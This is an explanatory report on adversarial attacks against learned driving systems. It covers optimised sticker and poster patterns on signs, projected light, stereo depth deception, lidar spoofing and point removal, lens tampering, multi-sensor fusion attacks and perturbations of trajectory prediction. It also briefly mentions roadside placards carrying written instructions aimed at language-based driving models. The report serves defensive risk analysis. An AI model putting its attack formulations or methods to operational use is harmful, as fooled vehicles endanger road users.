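# Adversarial attacks on perception and decision models in road vehicles: detection, layered defence and the acceptance of residual risk

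## Learned driving systems, adversarial inputs and residual risk

Road vehicles increasingly rely on machine learning to recognise their surroundings and choose how to drive. A learned model is a program whose rules come from statistical fitting to large collections of examples instead of from an engineer. A perception model turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a list of objects. A decision model predicts other road users' movements, plans the vehicle's path or outputs driving actions.

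Learned driving models make mistakes on ordinary roads. Since 2013 researchers have also known how to cause mistakes in image-recognition models on purpose, through changes that a person would often ignore. Defences developed since then have made these attacks harder, but no known defence rules them out. Manufacturers that sell vehicles with such models, and authorities that approve them, therefore accept some risk of attack. Whether that risk is justified depends on how the attacks work, how often a fooled model leads to a dangerous manoeuvre, and how effective the available defences are.

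### From a stop sign to the brake pedal

Autonomous driving systems usually run perception, planning and control in sequence, according to *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre. Engineers break each stage into smaller tasks and often build a separate model for each task.

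The car first senses the sign with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record its colour and lettering. Lidar sends out laser pulses and uses the echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, which gives the distance and shape of the post and plate. Radar does something similar with radio waves, in less detail but out to about 200 metres. Chi, Msahli and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (2024) that radar keeps working in rain and snow that can degrade lidar. The car depends mostly on the cameras for the sign's meaning, as opposed to its position, unless a stored map also lists the sign.

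A detector then searches the camera image, draws a box around each object and gives it a class, here "stop sign". Some designs pass the cropped box to a separate classifier, which only has to name what is in it. Signs are difficult to detect because they are small and can get lost when the networks compress the image. Tracking links the detections from one frame to the next. At 50 km/h, a camera running at 20 frames a second captures the sign about every 0.7 metres, or nearly 60 times over the last 40 metres. A misreading in one frame need not matter much, but one that persists for dozens of frames may.

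Prediction estimates where other road users will go, for instance whether a van on the crossing road will slow down. Planning works at three scales. Route planning picks the roads, behavioural planning picks a sequence of actions (stop before the junction, watch the crossing traffic, wait until the path is clear, go), and motion planning turns these actions into a trajectory that the car can physically follow. Control converts the trajectory into braking and steering, and continuously corrects for differences between the desired and measured speed.

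If the detector labels a stop sign "speed limit 45", the car can drive through the junction even when the planner and controller work perfectly, because they are acting on a false description. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, stress that the output of one model feeds directly into the next, with little human oversight or redundancy between them. Tests on whole vehicles are needed to determine how often errors spread this way.

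An end-to-end model replaces some or all of this chain with one network that maps sensor data to a path or a steering command. According to Dede and colleagues, the rationale is that separate modules waste computation and that uncertainty in an early module grows as it passes through the later ones. The drawback is that engineers have fewer intermediate results to check. In a modular car, an engineer can compare the list of objects with the map or the lidar data. An end-to-end network may produce no explicit record of a stop sign, though some designs also output an intermediate description.

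The consequences of a wrong output also depend on whether a person is supervising the car. The standard SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation on any road). At levels 1 and 2 (driver assistance), the car may steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road and correct it. At level 3, the system drives under limited conditions, and the person may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the car drives itself without human intervention under set conditions, such as on a given type of road. An attentive driver at level 2 will probably recognise a stop sign covered in stickers and brake, even if the car misreads it. At level 4, no one has to watch the road, so the vehicle's own systems must catch the error.

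### What makes an input adversarial

For road vehicles, an adversarial input is a scene or signal that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. The alteration may be in plain sight, as long as people take it for graffiti or dirt. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the narrower definition found in research on image classifiers, in which an adversarial example is a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, with the aim of causing a wrong output. This is too narrow for the road, where an attacker cannot set individual pixels. Chi and colleagues therefore define a physical attack by the manipulation of the scene and the response of the vehicle's sensors and models.

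The same missed stop sign can have other causes. A corroded connector or a flipped memory bit is a random hardware fault, which self-tests can often find. In fog or low sun, the hardware still works but receives poor data, usually across much of the image, so the car has some chance of noticing and slowing down. In a conventional computer intrusion, someone gets into the vehicle's electronics and changes code or forges messages, such as a command on the internal network. Authentication and signed software updates are meant to prevent this.

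None of these protections has much to grip when the cause is an adversarial input. The camera works, the air is clear, the code is the manufacturer's own and every message is authentic. The model computes exactly what its training led it to compute, and the answer is wrong. (Poisoning, the corruption of training data before the model reaches the car, is a separate problem.)

Adversarial attacks are harder to separate from natural causes of failure than from intrusion. Ordinary stickers, glare and heavy rain degrade sign recognition, and Dede and colleagues argue that deliberate and accidental failures stem from the same technical weaknesses, so that progress on one helps with the other. That seems right, but it does not follow that a model that copes well with rain will also cope with an attacker, and the earliest experiments gave reasons to doubt it.

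### From image classifiers to road signs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a set of photographs correctly, then labelled them all "ostrich" after changes that viewers could hardly see. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

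Szegedy and colleagues also found that images altered to fool one network could fool others, including networks with a different structure or separate training data. Across their pairs of digit classifiers, the second network's error rate on these images ranged from 2% to 87%.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples arise because much of a neural network behaves almost linearly, adding up many weighted inputs. A tiny change to one pixel does little, but thousands of tiny changes that all shift the sum in the same direction can have a large effect. Random noise shifts it in both directions and mostly cancels out. A control experiment in the paper supports this explanation. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits, and networks trained on random noise of the same maximum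 size did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4%.

These earlier attacks were all carried out on image files. Two papers from 2016 brought the research closer to road conditions. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) altered a digital picture of a stop sign so that a classifier read it as a yield sign, and suggested that stickers or paint might do the same to a real sign. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reported that a large fraction of altered images still misled the classifier when it received them through a mobile phone's camera.

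Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), however, argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the attack would fail because a car sees a sign from changing distances and angles. They photographed A4 prints of clean and altered stop signs from half a metre and from 1.5 metres, to imitate full-size signs a few metres away. At the shorter distance, their detector found 65% of the clean prints and 29% of those with one kind of alteration. At the longer distance, the alteration made almost no difference, with 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones detected.

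The experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. The detector missed 72% of clean signs, which left little room to measure an attack's effect. One coarser pattern, made for a classifier, became more effective with distance, and at 1.5 metres recognition fell to 7%, compared with 30% for clean prints. The attack methods also optimised for a single digital image and did not account for viewpoint. Lu and colleagues were right to ask whether anyone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

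In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used a few black and white stickers to make a classifier misread a real stop sign. They optimised a single pattern over many photographs of a sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. They confined the pattern to patches on the sign's surface and allowed for the colours a printer can reproduce. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label, such as "speed limit 45", to every image in the laboratory and to 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

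The second figure is a model-level success rate, meaning the share of frames or images in which the attacked model errs as the attacker intended. The researchers had built the classifier themselves, it worked on cropped pictures of signs, and no vehicle acted on its output. The objection about detectors did not last long either. Before the end of the year, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had fooled two standard detectors, including with physical objects, although the alterations had to be large (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017).

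### What the attacker knows and can touch

Eykholt and colleagues used a white-box attack, which means they had full access to the model and could calculate how each change to the image would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, for example its type but not its parameters.

An attacker who does not know a model's internals can still fool it with a transfer attack, which uses adversarial inputs built against a different model. Papernot and colleagues had the target model label a small set of images, then trained a substitute model on the answers. They generated new images in the directions where the substitute's output changed fastest, had the target label those too, and repeated the cycle. Finally, they built adversarial inputs against the substitute, whose internals they knew, and sent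 them to the target, a commercial online classifier, which misclassified 84.24% of them. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports rates of 96.19% and 88.94% for models hosted by Amazon and Google, after only 800 queries each.

These services returned a label for every query, which a car does not readily do, but an attacker has other options. Chi and colleagues assume an attacker who finds an open-source model with an equivalent function and who may be able to buy the same sensors or even the same vehicle. Eykholt and colleagues go further and defend the white-box assumption, arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close approximation of the car's model. Developers would be unwise to rely on secrecy for more than delay. Attacks do not transfer reliably between models, as the early digit experiments showed, but an attacker with a test car can discard the patterns that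 fail.

An adaptive attack is designed to get past a known defence, for instance by searching only for patterns that a particular filter lets through. A defence that stops attacks designed without knowledge of it may therefore do much worse once its workings are public.

The scene is the easiest target to reach physically. Anyone can put a sticker on a sign, place an object at the roadside or project an image onto a wall. Chi and colleagues class printed patches as cheap but easy for people to notice. Someone who can reach the parked car could alter the sensor's surface, for example by putting a translucent film over the camera lens. An attacker can also target the signal on its way to the sensor. Lidar and radar measure the echoes of their own pulses and generally cannot verify where an echo came from, so a suitable transmitter can supply false ones. Such equipment can be expensive and needs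 aiming, but its user can switch it on for one chosen car, whereas a sticker stays in place for every car that passes.

### Residual risk with and without an opponent

In engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. It is never zero, whether for brakes and tyres or for learned models, and engineers accept it when it falls below a stated threshold.

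Safety engineering developed to deal with unintended failures. A supplier can test thousands of components and estimate how many will fail per million hours. Suppose, using invented figures, that a camera system misses a stop sign on one approach in 1,000 and a separate map check also fails on one in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in a million approaches. Engineers use calculations like this to justify much of the redundancy in cars.

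A failure rate measured in ordinary driving does not predict how often a model will fail under attack, or how much harm those failures will cause. A perception model might misread only one sign in 10,000, and only under a peculiar pattern of dirt, so its average record would be excellent. But someone who discovers the pattern can paint it on a sign at a blind junction, at a time of their choosing, and every car with that model may then misread that sign. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in similar terms, as low-probability pockets that random sampling seldom finds but optimisation finds efficiently. More test miles sample the same roads more densely, which does little to reveal the failures that a deliberate search would find.

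Multiplying the failure probabilities of two checks gives the wrong combined risk because an attacker can look for one alteration that defeats both. This is a realistic possibility if the second check is another neural network trained on similar data, since an input that fools one model can also fool another.

Security engineering starts from the attacker. It considers what someone would gain from an attack and how much skill, equipment and time it would take. Engineers use this to judge how feasible an attack is, because attacks don't occur regularly enough to measure their frequency. In 2021 Dede and colleagues found that the known cases against learned driving functions came from theoretical work and controlled experiments. The lack of recorded attacks outside research may mean that the threat is small, or only that nobody has yet had a reason to try, and a single published method could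 lead to attacks. The car industry uses hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to rate malfunctions and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to rate deliberate attacks. A sticker on a stop sign fits neither method well, because no part has broken and nobody has entered the vehicle's computers.

No single measure is enough, so designers use defence in depth, which means several protective layers arranged so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. For the stop sign, these layers might include a perception model that is harder to fool, a runtime check that flags a sign whose class keeps changing, and a map that lists the junction. The layers protect against an attacker only to the extent that they fail independently, because an attacker has reason to look for a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several layers at once.

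## Attacks on cameras, lidar, radar and sensor fusion

The sticker attack on a stop sign worked because Eykholt and colleagues optimised one pattern over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. Many other physical attacks use the same kind of search, with different surfaces, sensors and intended errors.

### The search for a pattern

In mathematical terms, the attacker tries to

maximise over δ:  Eₜ [ L( f( t(x, M·δ) ), y ) ]

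Here x is the scene without the attack, and δ is the pattern, stored as a colour value for each point of a surface. M is a mask that equals 1 where the attacker can place the pattern and 0 elsewhere, so M·δ leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. The letter t stands for one set of viewing conditions, such as 20 metres away, slightly to the left and in low sun. Under those conditions, a camera would record the altered scene as the image t(x, M·δ). The perception model f turns this image into an output, and y is the correct output, such as "stop sign". The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from y, and Eₜ is the average loss over all the conditions the attacker wants to cover.

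An attacker with white-box access can improve a pattern step by step. A program inserts an arbitrary starting pattern into many views and computes the average loss. It then works out which slight colour change at each point would raise that average, adjusts all the points, and repeats. A black-box attacker can run the same search on a substitute model, or try out candidate patterns and keep the ones that do the most damage.

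The loss determines what kind of error the pattern causes. A detector scores many candidate boxes in each image and keeps those with high enough confidence. A hiding attack aims to make the detector miss a real object or sign, so the loss rises as the confidence of every box around the object or sign falls. An appearing attack aims to make the detector report something that is not there, so the loss rises with the confidence of a box in an empty part of the scene. An attack on a sign can also leave the box in place and change only its label.

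Because the search maximises an average, the finished pattern can still fail from some positions. If it works in 80% of views, the failures could be single frames scattered along the approach, which a tracker might smooth over, or they could all fall in the last few metres, where the car correctly recognises the sign but too late to brake. The model-level success rate is 80% in both cases.

### Signs, road surfaces and projected light

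Eykholt and colleagues called their version of this search Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. They wanted one particular wrong label, so they minimised the distance to that label instead of maximising the distance from the right one:

minimise over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + Eₓ [ J( f( x + T(M·δ) ), y′ ) ]

In this version, x is a photograph from a set that shows stop signs under various conditions, and Eₓ is the average over that set. T fits the pattern onto the sign in each photograph. y′ is the label the attacker wants, and J is the loss measured against it. ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the alteration, and the weight λ sets how strongly the search favours small ones. N(δ) grows when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Requiring printable colours may not weaken an attack much. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, a study of distance estimation discussed below, found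 that removing a similar term made its attack only slightly stronger.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes two forms of the attack, which differ in the mask that limits where the sign can be altered. In the poster form, the pattern may cover the whole sign, and the attacker lays a full-size print over the real one. In the sticker form, the mask allows changes only in certain parts of the sign. A poster gives the search a larger area to alter, but stickers are easier to mistake for ordinary vandalism.

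RP2 is now mainly of historical interest, because it targeted a classifier. Both that review and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) report that the altered signs did not fool the leading detectors of the time. A classifier gives one answer per picture. A detector scores overlapping boxes of several sizes, and a hiding attack has to suppress every box that fits the sign. Later attacks on detectors kept the idea of averaging over views. According to the overview of the field in *AdvMTO* (2026), camera attacks now optimise camouflage for whole surfaces under varying viewpoints and environmental conditions, and some also aim to look natural or to transfer between models. How well sign attacks work on the recognition systems of cars on sale is a separate question, which only tests on those systems can answer. (Signs that carry written instructions for language-based driving models rely on the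 model's ability to read, so they need no optimised pattern.)

An attacker can also alter the road surface. A lane model detects long, thin lines of contrast and fits a lane to them, so a few marks that line up, or a dirty-looking patch that breaks up a real line, can in principle shift the model's estimate of the lane. The same formula applies, with y as the true position of the lane and L as the sideways error. The error need not be large to take a car out of its lane, because a car 1.9 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has only 80 centimetres to spare on each side.

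*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes an appearing attack on a camera-based detector that locates vehicles and pedestrians in three dimensions. Posters lying on the road make the detector report an obstacle where a human driver sees only tarmac. A generator network first learns to produce posters that look like road surface and work in many scenes, and a search then adjusts the poster to a given scene. Flat prints can fool the detector because a camera records directions but not depths, so a shape on the ground can produce the same image as an upright object further away. The paper presents low cost as an advantage over lidar attacks, which usually need lasers or industrial 3D printers.

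Projected light leaves nothing behind once the attacker switches it off. An attacker can project it onto an object or straight into the camera lens. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes attacks that exploit two ordinary properties of cameras. Bright light bounces between the glass elements of a lens and forms faint "ghost" images elsewhere in the picture, and automatic exposure darkens the rest of the scene in response to the glare. By projecting patterns from a distance, the researchers made nonexistent objects appear in the image and changed how real ones looked. The attacker does not have to touch the sign or the car, but has to keep the light on the lens.

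### Making obstacles look nearer or further away

A car must also estimate how far away an object is. With a single camera, a model infers distance from learned cues, such as the apparent size of a car or the way parallel lines converge. *π-Jack*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, describes a physical attack that exploits the models' heavy reliance on perspective cues by "hijacking" those cues in the scene. The attack is meant to overcome a practical difficulty of earlier ones, which required access to the target object without anyone noticing.

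A stereo camera has better information. It takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and a nearby object shifts more between them than a distant one. The distance follows from

Z = F·B / d

where Z is the distance to the object, F the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the two lenses, and d the disparity, which is the number of pixels by which the object shifts between the pictures. The difficult step is matching, because the software has to decide which point in the right-hand picture corresponds to a given point in the left-hand one. On a surface that repeats, several points look equally good.

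That choice can change the estimated distance by several metres, as an example with invented figures shows. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an obstacle at 12 metres has a disparity of 10 pixels. If the obstacle has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, two other disparities would match almost as well: 6 pixels, which would put it at 20 metres, and 14 pixels, which would put it at about 8.6 metres.

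*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses this ambiguity to make obstacles appear either closer or further away, as the attacker chooses. It traces the weakness to how stereo cameras sample a scene into pixels and how they are calibrated, both of which can affect the matching result. The attack needs only simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. The researchers tested it on two widely used matching algorithms, three learned models, a model that fuses stereo images with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or up to 12 metres closer than they were.

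The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which a team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making the perception system judge part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. Even a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. In a real driving setting, half a second of exposure triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack remained feasible at up to 40 km/h, a speed at which a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second.

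These are strong results for such a simple attack, but the shifts of 20 and 12 metres are maximums for one camera, and the vehicle tests took place at a controlled site. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same error can occur without an attacker, for instance at a fence with regular stripes. Ordinary safety testing can therefore find the weakness too, which makes fixing it easier to justify.

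*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures which fooled stereo models in digital images worked poorly as printed patches. Adding regular gaps between the repeats, which turns the pattern into stripes, made the patches much more effective. Patches with jointly optimised stripes and texture misled two learned models, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and an Intel RealSense camera under real-world conditions.

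*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that patches optimised pixel by pixel against one stereo model transferred poorly to others. Its proposed attack, PatchHunter, instead searches arrangements of a few basic shapes for patterns that disrupt assumptions common to all these models. Together with the Florida results, this suggests that a stereo attack can work without knowledge of the target model if it exploits how stereo models match the two images.

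A car may not brake for an obstacle that looks further away than it is. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes an attack that covers an entire vehicle with a texture that stays consistent between the two camera views. In experiments on Baidu's open-source driving platform Apollo, the automated car kept its speed and lane and hit the vehicle from behind. In a simulated scene, an adversarial texture made a human figure blend into the background of the depth map. Textures built against one stereo model could also work against others.

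*DoubleStar* uses light to make stereo cameras measure an obstacle where there is none, by combining lens flare with weaknesses in stereo matching. It works at long range, against drones as well as vehicles.

### How false echoes deceive a lidar

Lidar needs no matching, because it times the echo of each laser pulse and calculates

r = c·τ / 2

where r is the distance, c the speed of light and τ the time between pulse and echo. The division by two accounts for the journey out and back. An echo from a car 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds, and an error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres.

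An attacker can create a false point by sending the lidar a pulse of the right wavelength that it registers as an echo. The pulse's arrival time determines where the point appears. A pulse that arrives after the true echo produces a point behind the real object. To place a point in front of the object, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire, so that the pulse arrives before the true echo.

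Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) carried out the first security study of lidar perception in automated vehicles. They tried to make an obstacle appear close in front of the car and found that injecting points blindly was not enough, because a learned detector reports an object only when the points roughly form the shape of one. The attacker must therefore search for δ much as with a printed pattern, except that δ now describes the positions of false points instead of colours.

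The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a simpler way to produce a convincing shape. In the PLA-LiDAR attack, the attacker records the points of a real object with a lidar of the same model as the target, then replays them to the target. This requires a matching sensor but no knowledge of the detector. In a second variant, the attacker calculates the points, either to create a false detection box in empty space or to suppress the boxes around a real object. The researchers could inject thousands of points.

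Attackers can also make real points disappear, which is arguably more dangerous because the car may drive into a solid object. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) uses delayed echoes to shift some of an object's points further from the car and outside the object's bounding box, leaving too few inside for the detector to recognise the object. The attack is black-box because it depends on the sensor's physics, not the model's details.

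*You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that exploits the built-in filter lidars use to discard echoes from closer than a minimum distance. The attacker creates a false echo inside this zone, and the lidar gives it priority over the true one. The filter then discards the false echo, so the real point disappears and no false point replaces it. The attack removed points whether the lidar was set to report the strongest echo of each pulse, the last echo, or both.

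### What limits a lidar attacker

Attackers can now control much more of a lidar's view than the 2021 study assumed. That study limited them to 200 false points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, which covers about the width of a car at a distance of 10 metres. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues presented stronger attacks in a 2024 study of newer lidars. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) puts the best injection attack at about 7,000 points, or 99% of those within 83 degrees. The best removal attack can delete almost all points within 80 degrees, an angle wide enough to cover the whole road ahead, including the pavements.

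SLAMSpoof tests these methods on three common localisation algorithms, which work out where the car is by comparing lidar points with a map. An attack can shift the car's estimated position, which could matter even if the detector recognises every object correctly.

Newer lidars have two features that make false echoes harder to time. Timing randomisation varies the intervals between pulses, so an attacker cannot easily predict the next one. Pulse fingerprinting gives each pulse a signature, so the lidar can reject echoes that lack it. Both should work best against an attacker who wants to make a specific object appear at a specific place. Removing an object is less demanding. According to the survey *Navigating Threats*, the high-frequency removal attack fires pulses so rapidly that it does not need to synchronise with the lidar. The survey therefore describes the newer sensors as differently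 vulnerable rather than secure.

A laser attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to keep the beam on a small sensor window, which moves almost 14 metres every second at 50 km/h. Most early experiments avoided this problem by using stationary equipment. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then moved their attacks from the laboratory to the road, targeting vehicles at high speed and over long distances, in work that both *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) cite. Speed and distance make an attack harder, but a safety case should not assume that they prevent one.

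*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) uses electromagnetic interference to disturb the lidar's electronics instead of its optics, so the attack needs no precise aim. The researchers tested five commercial lidars, three that rotate and two that steer the beam with tiny mirrors, and measured the effect on five detection models. They could remove points, add false ones, and switch off two of the lidars. On one older lidar, the VLP-16, they injected more than 16,000 false points, compared with fewer than 3,000 for the best laser attack at the same rotation speed. (SLAMSpoof gives a figure of 7,000 for laser attacks, but such counts depend on the lidar and how fast it spins.) The researchers report hiding an object at a distance of only 5 metres, which would suit an attacker in the next lane better than one on a bridge.

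These limits do not apply to passive objects. *Seeing is Deceiving* uses mirrors, which deflect the lidar's own pulses so that the sensor measures a different part of the scene. The echoes carry the correct fingerprint and arrive at the correct time for the path they took. Objects with specially designed shapes also return genuine echoes. Pulse coding cannot reject either kind of echo, because it only tests whether a pulse came from the lidar.

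### Radar

Radar also measures echoes, but most automotive radars transmit a continuous radio wave of rising frequency instead of short pulses. The difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies gives the distance, and the change in the echo from one sweep to the next gives the speed. An attacker who transmits a suitably shifted copy of the wave can in principle create a false object at any distance and speed, but as with lidar, the copy has to match the sensor's timing.

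Adding radar to a camera does not guarantee good results, even when only the camera is disturbed. *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks* tested five fusion algorithms on camera images blurred to imitate a disturbance of the camera's stabiliser. The radar data were unchanged, yet all five algorithms performed worse as the blur increased. The results are preliminary. Because the blur was not optimised to cause errors, a targeted attack on the camera would probably do at least as much harm.

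### Tampering with the lens or sensor cover

An alteration to the camera lens affects everything the camera sees. The method in *Adversarial camera stickers* places a sticker with small translucent dots on the lens. The dots are so close to the lens that they appear only as faint blurs, which a person would hardly notice. The attacker does not have to alter each sign or object separately, but one fixed pattern has to work on many different scenes.

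Scratches on a lens have a similar effect and look like normal wear. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), they produce streaks of light in the image. With real cameras, these streaks clearly shifted the distances reported by a single-camera depth model and by a 3D detector. The attack also worked on a commercial stereo camera with only one lens scratched, because stereo matching needs both images and an error in either can spoil the result.

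Software defences offered little help. Removing flare from the images reduced the error but could erase real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the error larger. The researchers retrained the model on attacked images, then defeated it again with a new search. They conclude that an effective defence probably has to inspect the optical path.

At the vehicle security conference VehicleSec in August 2026, researchers from Munich presented an attack of this kind that works on lidar as well as cameras. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes this "perspective-shift" attack, in which the attacker sticks a particular tape over the sensor to change the perspective from which the sensor appears to view the scene. The attacker needs physical contact with the car but no access to its software or models.

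Laskov regards the attacker's need to touch the car as a weak obstacle, because the sensors are on the outside and few owners check them for tape. This is a fair point for private cars parked on the street, but a weaker one for robotaxi fleets, whose operators can inspect and clean the sensors every day. The need for contact also limits the scale of the attack, because each piece of tape affects only one vehicle.

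### Attacks on several sensors at once

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. If an attacker hides a van from the camera, the lidar should still detect it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, note that most production systems for automated driving already used fusion, and that its value as a defence rests on the assumption that the attacker does not, or cannot, attack all the sensors at once.

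Researchers tested whether a single solid object could fool camera and lidar together. Changing the object's shape affects both sensors, because shape determines where laser pulses bounce back as well as the outline and shading in the camera image. Finding a suitable shape was harder than designing a sticker, because the researchers could not directly calculate how a small change in shape would affect the sensing process or the step in which lidar software groups points into cells, and had to work around both. The object fooled the fusion system from different vehicle positions, and the attack transferred between fusion algorithms. It also worked with a 3D-printed object recorded by real cameras and lidar. A miss by both sensors due to the object's shape is a common-cause failure, so engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of camera and lidar to estimate how often both will miss such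 an object.

More recent detectors convert the data from all sensors into a shared map of the scene from above, known as a bird's-eye view. Many also use earlier frames, which could make an attack harder to sustain as the car moves and the detector accumulates evidence. *AdvMTO* addresses this by generating the camera and lidar data from the same model of an object and including past observations in its search for an attack that makes the detector miss that object. It cites another attack, SABER, in which an object at a fixed place in the scene can disrupt the detection of other vehicles, including ones the attacker has never touched.

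Yang et al. (2025), in *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the camera and lidar data directly. When they disturbed every type of data a model used, the attack succeeded almost every time. Adversarial inputs built against one fusion model, DAL, also severely degraded another, BEVFusion, which has quite a different architecture. A roadside attacker lacks such precise control over the data, so the near-perfect success rate is an upper limit. The transfer result is more worrying, because it suggests that a different fusion model may not help much as a backup.

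Attackers don't always need to target every sensor. *AdvMTO* also cites work in which patches aimed only at the camera compromised camera-lidar fusion. A fusion network learns how much to rely on each sensor from ordinary driving data, where cameras are usually right, and this training doesn't ensure that it will rely on the lidar when the camera is wrong.

Attackers can also exploit what one sensor cannot check. A camera shows an object's direction well but its distance poorly. False lidar points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance therefore agree with the camera image, and the system may report the car at the wrong distance. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) describes research on this attack, which spoofs only the lidar. The attacker has to place the points within the narrow cone between the camera and the car, so precise control matters more than the number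 of points.

With more equipment, an attacker can send coordinated false signals to several sensors, as in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), which targets camera and lidar together. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on perception, combines infrared light with lidar spoofing in a simulation and concludes that "attackers exploit the very redundancy meant to ensure safety". This proof of concept does not show that anyone could keep both signals aligned on a moving car. Fusion still makes an attack more difficult, since two coordinated transmitters are harder to operate than one sticker, but a 3D-printed object avoids most of that extra effort.

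The Duke researchers suggest that full protection may require cars to share data with nearby vehicles or to add 3D cameras to check distances optically. Stereo cameras would provide this check and expose a lidar spoofer who relies on the camera's poor sense of distance. But they are vulnerable to repeating patterns, as Bhupathiraju and colleagues found, so the lidar and stereo measurements would protect each other only as long as the attacker could not shift both distances by the same amount.

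## Attacks on prediction, planning and language-based driving models

A car can detect every vehicle, sign and cone in the right place and still drive badly if its decision model misuses that information. For example, it may brake for a lane change that never happens, or follow an instruction on a placard that a stranger taped to a post.

### False forecasts from real movements

A trajectory prediction model takes the positions of nearby road users over the last few seconds and estimates their positions over the next few. It learns from recorded traffic that certain small movements tend to come before larger ones. A car that drifts towards the lane marking, for example, is often about to change lanes.

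Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) turned this into an attack in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They searched for small changes to another vehicle's past path that would make the forecast as wrong as possible. In simplified form, the attacker tries to

maximise over δ:  ‖ f(h + δ) − s ‖

Here h is the other car's recorded path, δ is the shift in its position at each moment, f is the prediction model, and s is the path the car takes afterwards. The search resembles the one for a printed pattern, but vehicle physics limits the shifts, because someone has to be able to drive the altered path. Across three prediction models and three datasets, the attack increased the prediction error by more than 150%.

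An example with invented figures shows how this could cause harm. A car in the next lane drifts 40 centimetres towards the marking over two seconds. At that rate, it would move another 60 centimetres in the next three seconds, but a model that has learned how lane changes begin may forecast a full lane change of 3.5 metres, into the space just ahead of the automated car. The automated car then brakes hard unnecessarily, which is dangerous if a lorry is close behind.

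Cross-checking the sensors would not expose this attack, because the positions they report are true. However, the attack is hard to carry out, because the attacker has to drive beside the target and follow a computed path to within a few decimetres, and the forecast also depends on surrounding traffic. Zhang and colleagues showed in case studies that a wrong forecast could lead to an unsafe decision, but they measured the forecast errors on recorded traffic. Careless drivers also weave within their lanes, so developers have ordinary safety reasons to make prediction models robust to such movements.

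### End-to-end models

With end-to-end models, an attacker can directly target the planned path. Developers often train these models by imitation. TransFuser, which combines camera images with lidar, learned from 228,000 simulated frames of driving by a rule-based expert program. A competent expert seldom leaves its lane, so such data contain few examples of recovery. A small push off course can therefore take the model into situations it handles worse, and the errors grow.

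Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) attacked two driving models, TransFuser and SimLingo, in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which passes camera images through a language model and outputs driving actions. The researchers targeted a component that both models share, the Transformer, which is a type of network that calculates how much each part of its input matters to the others.

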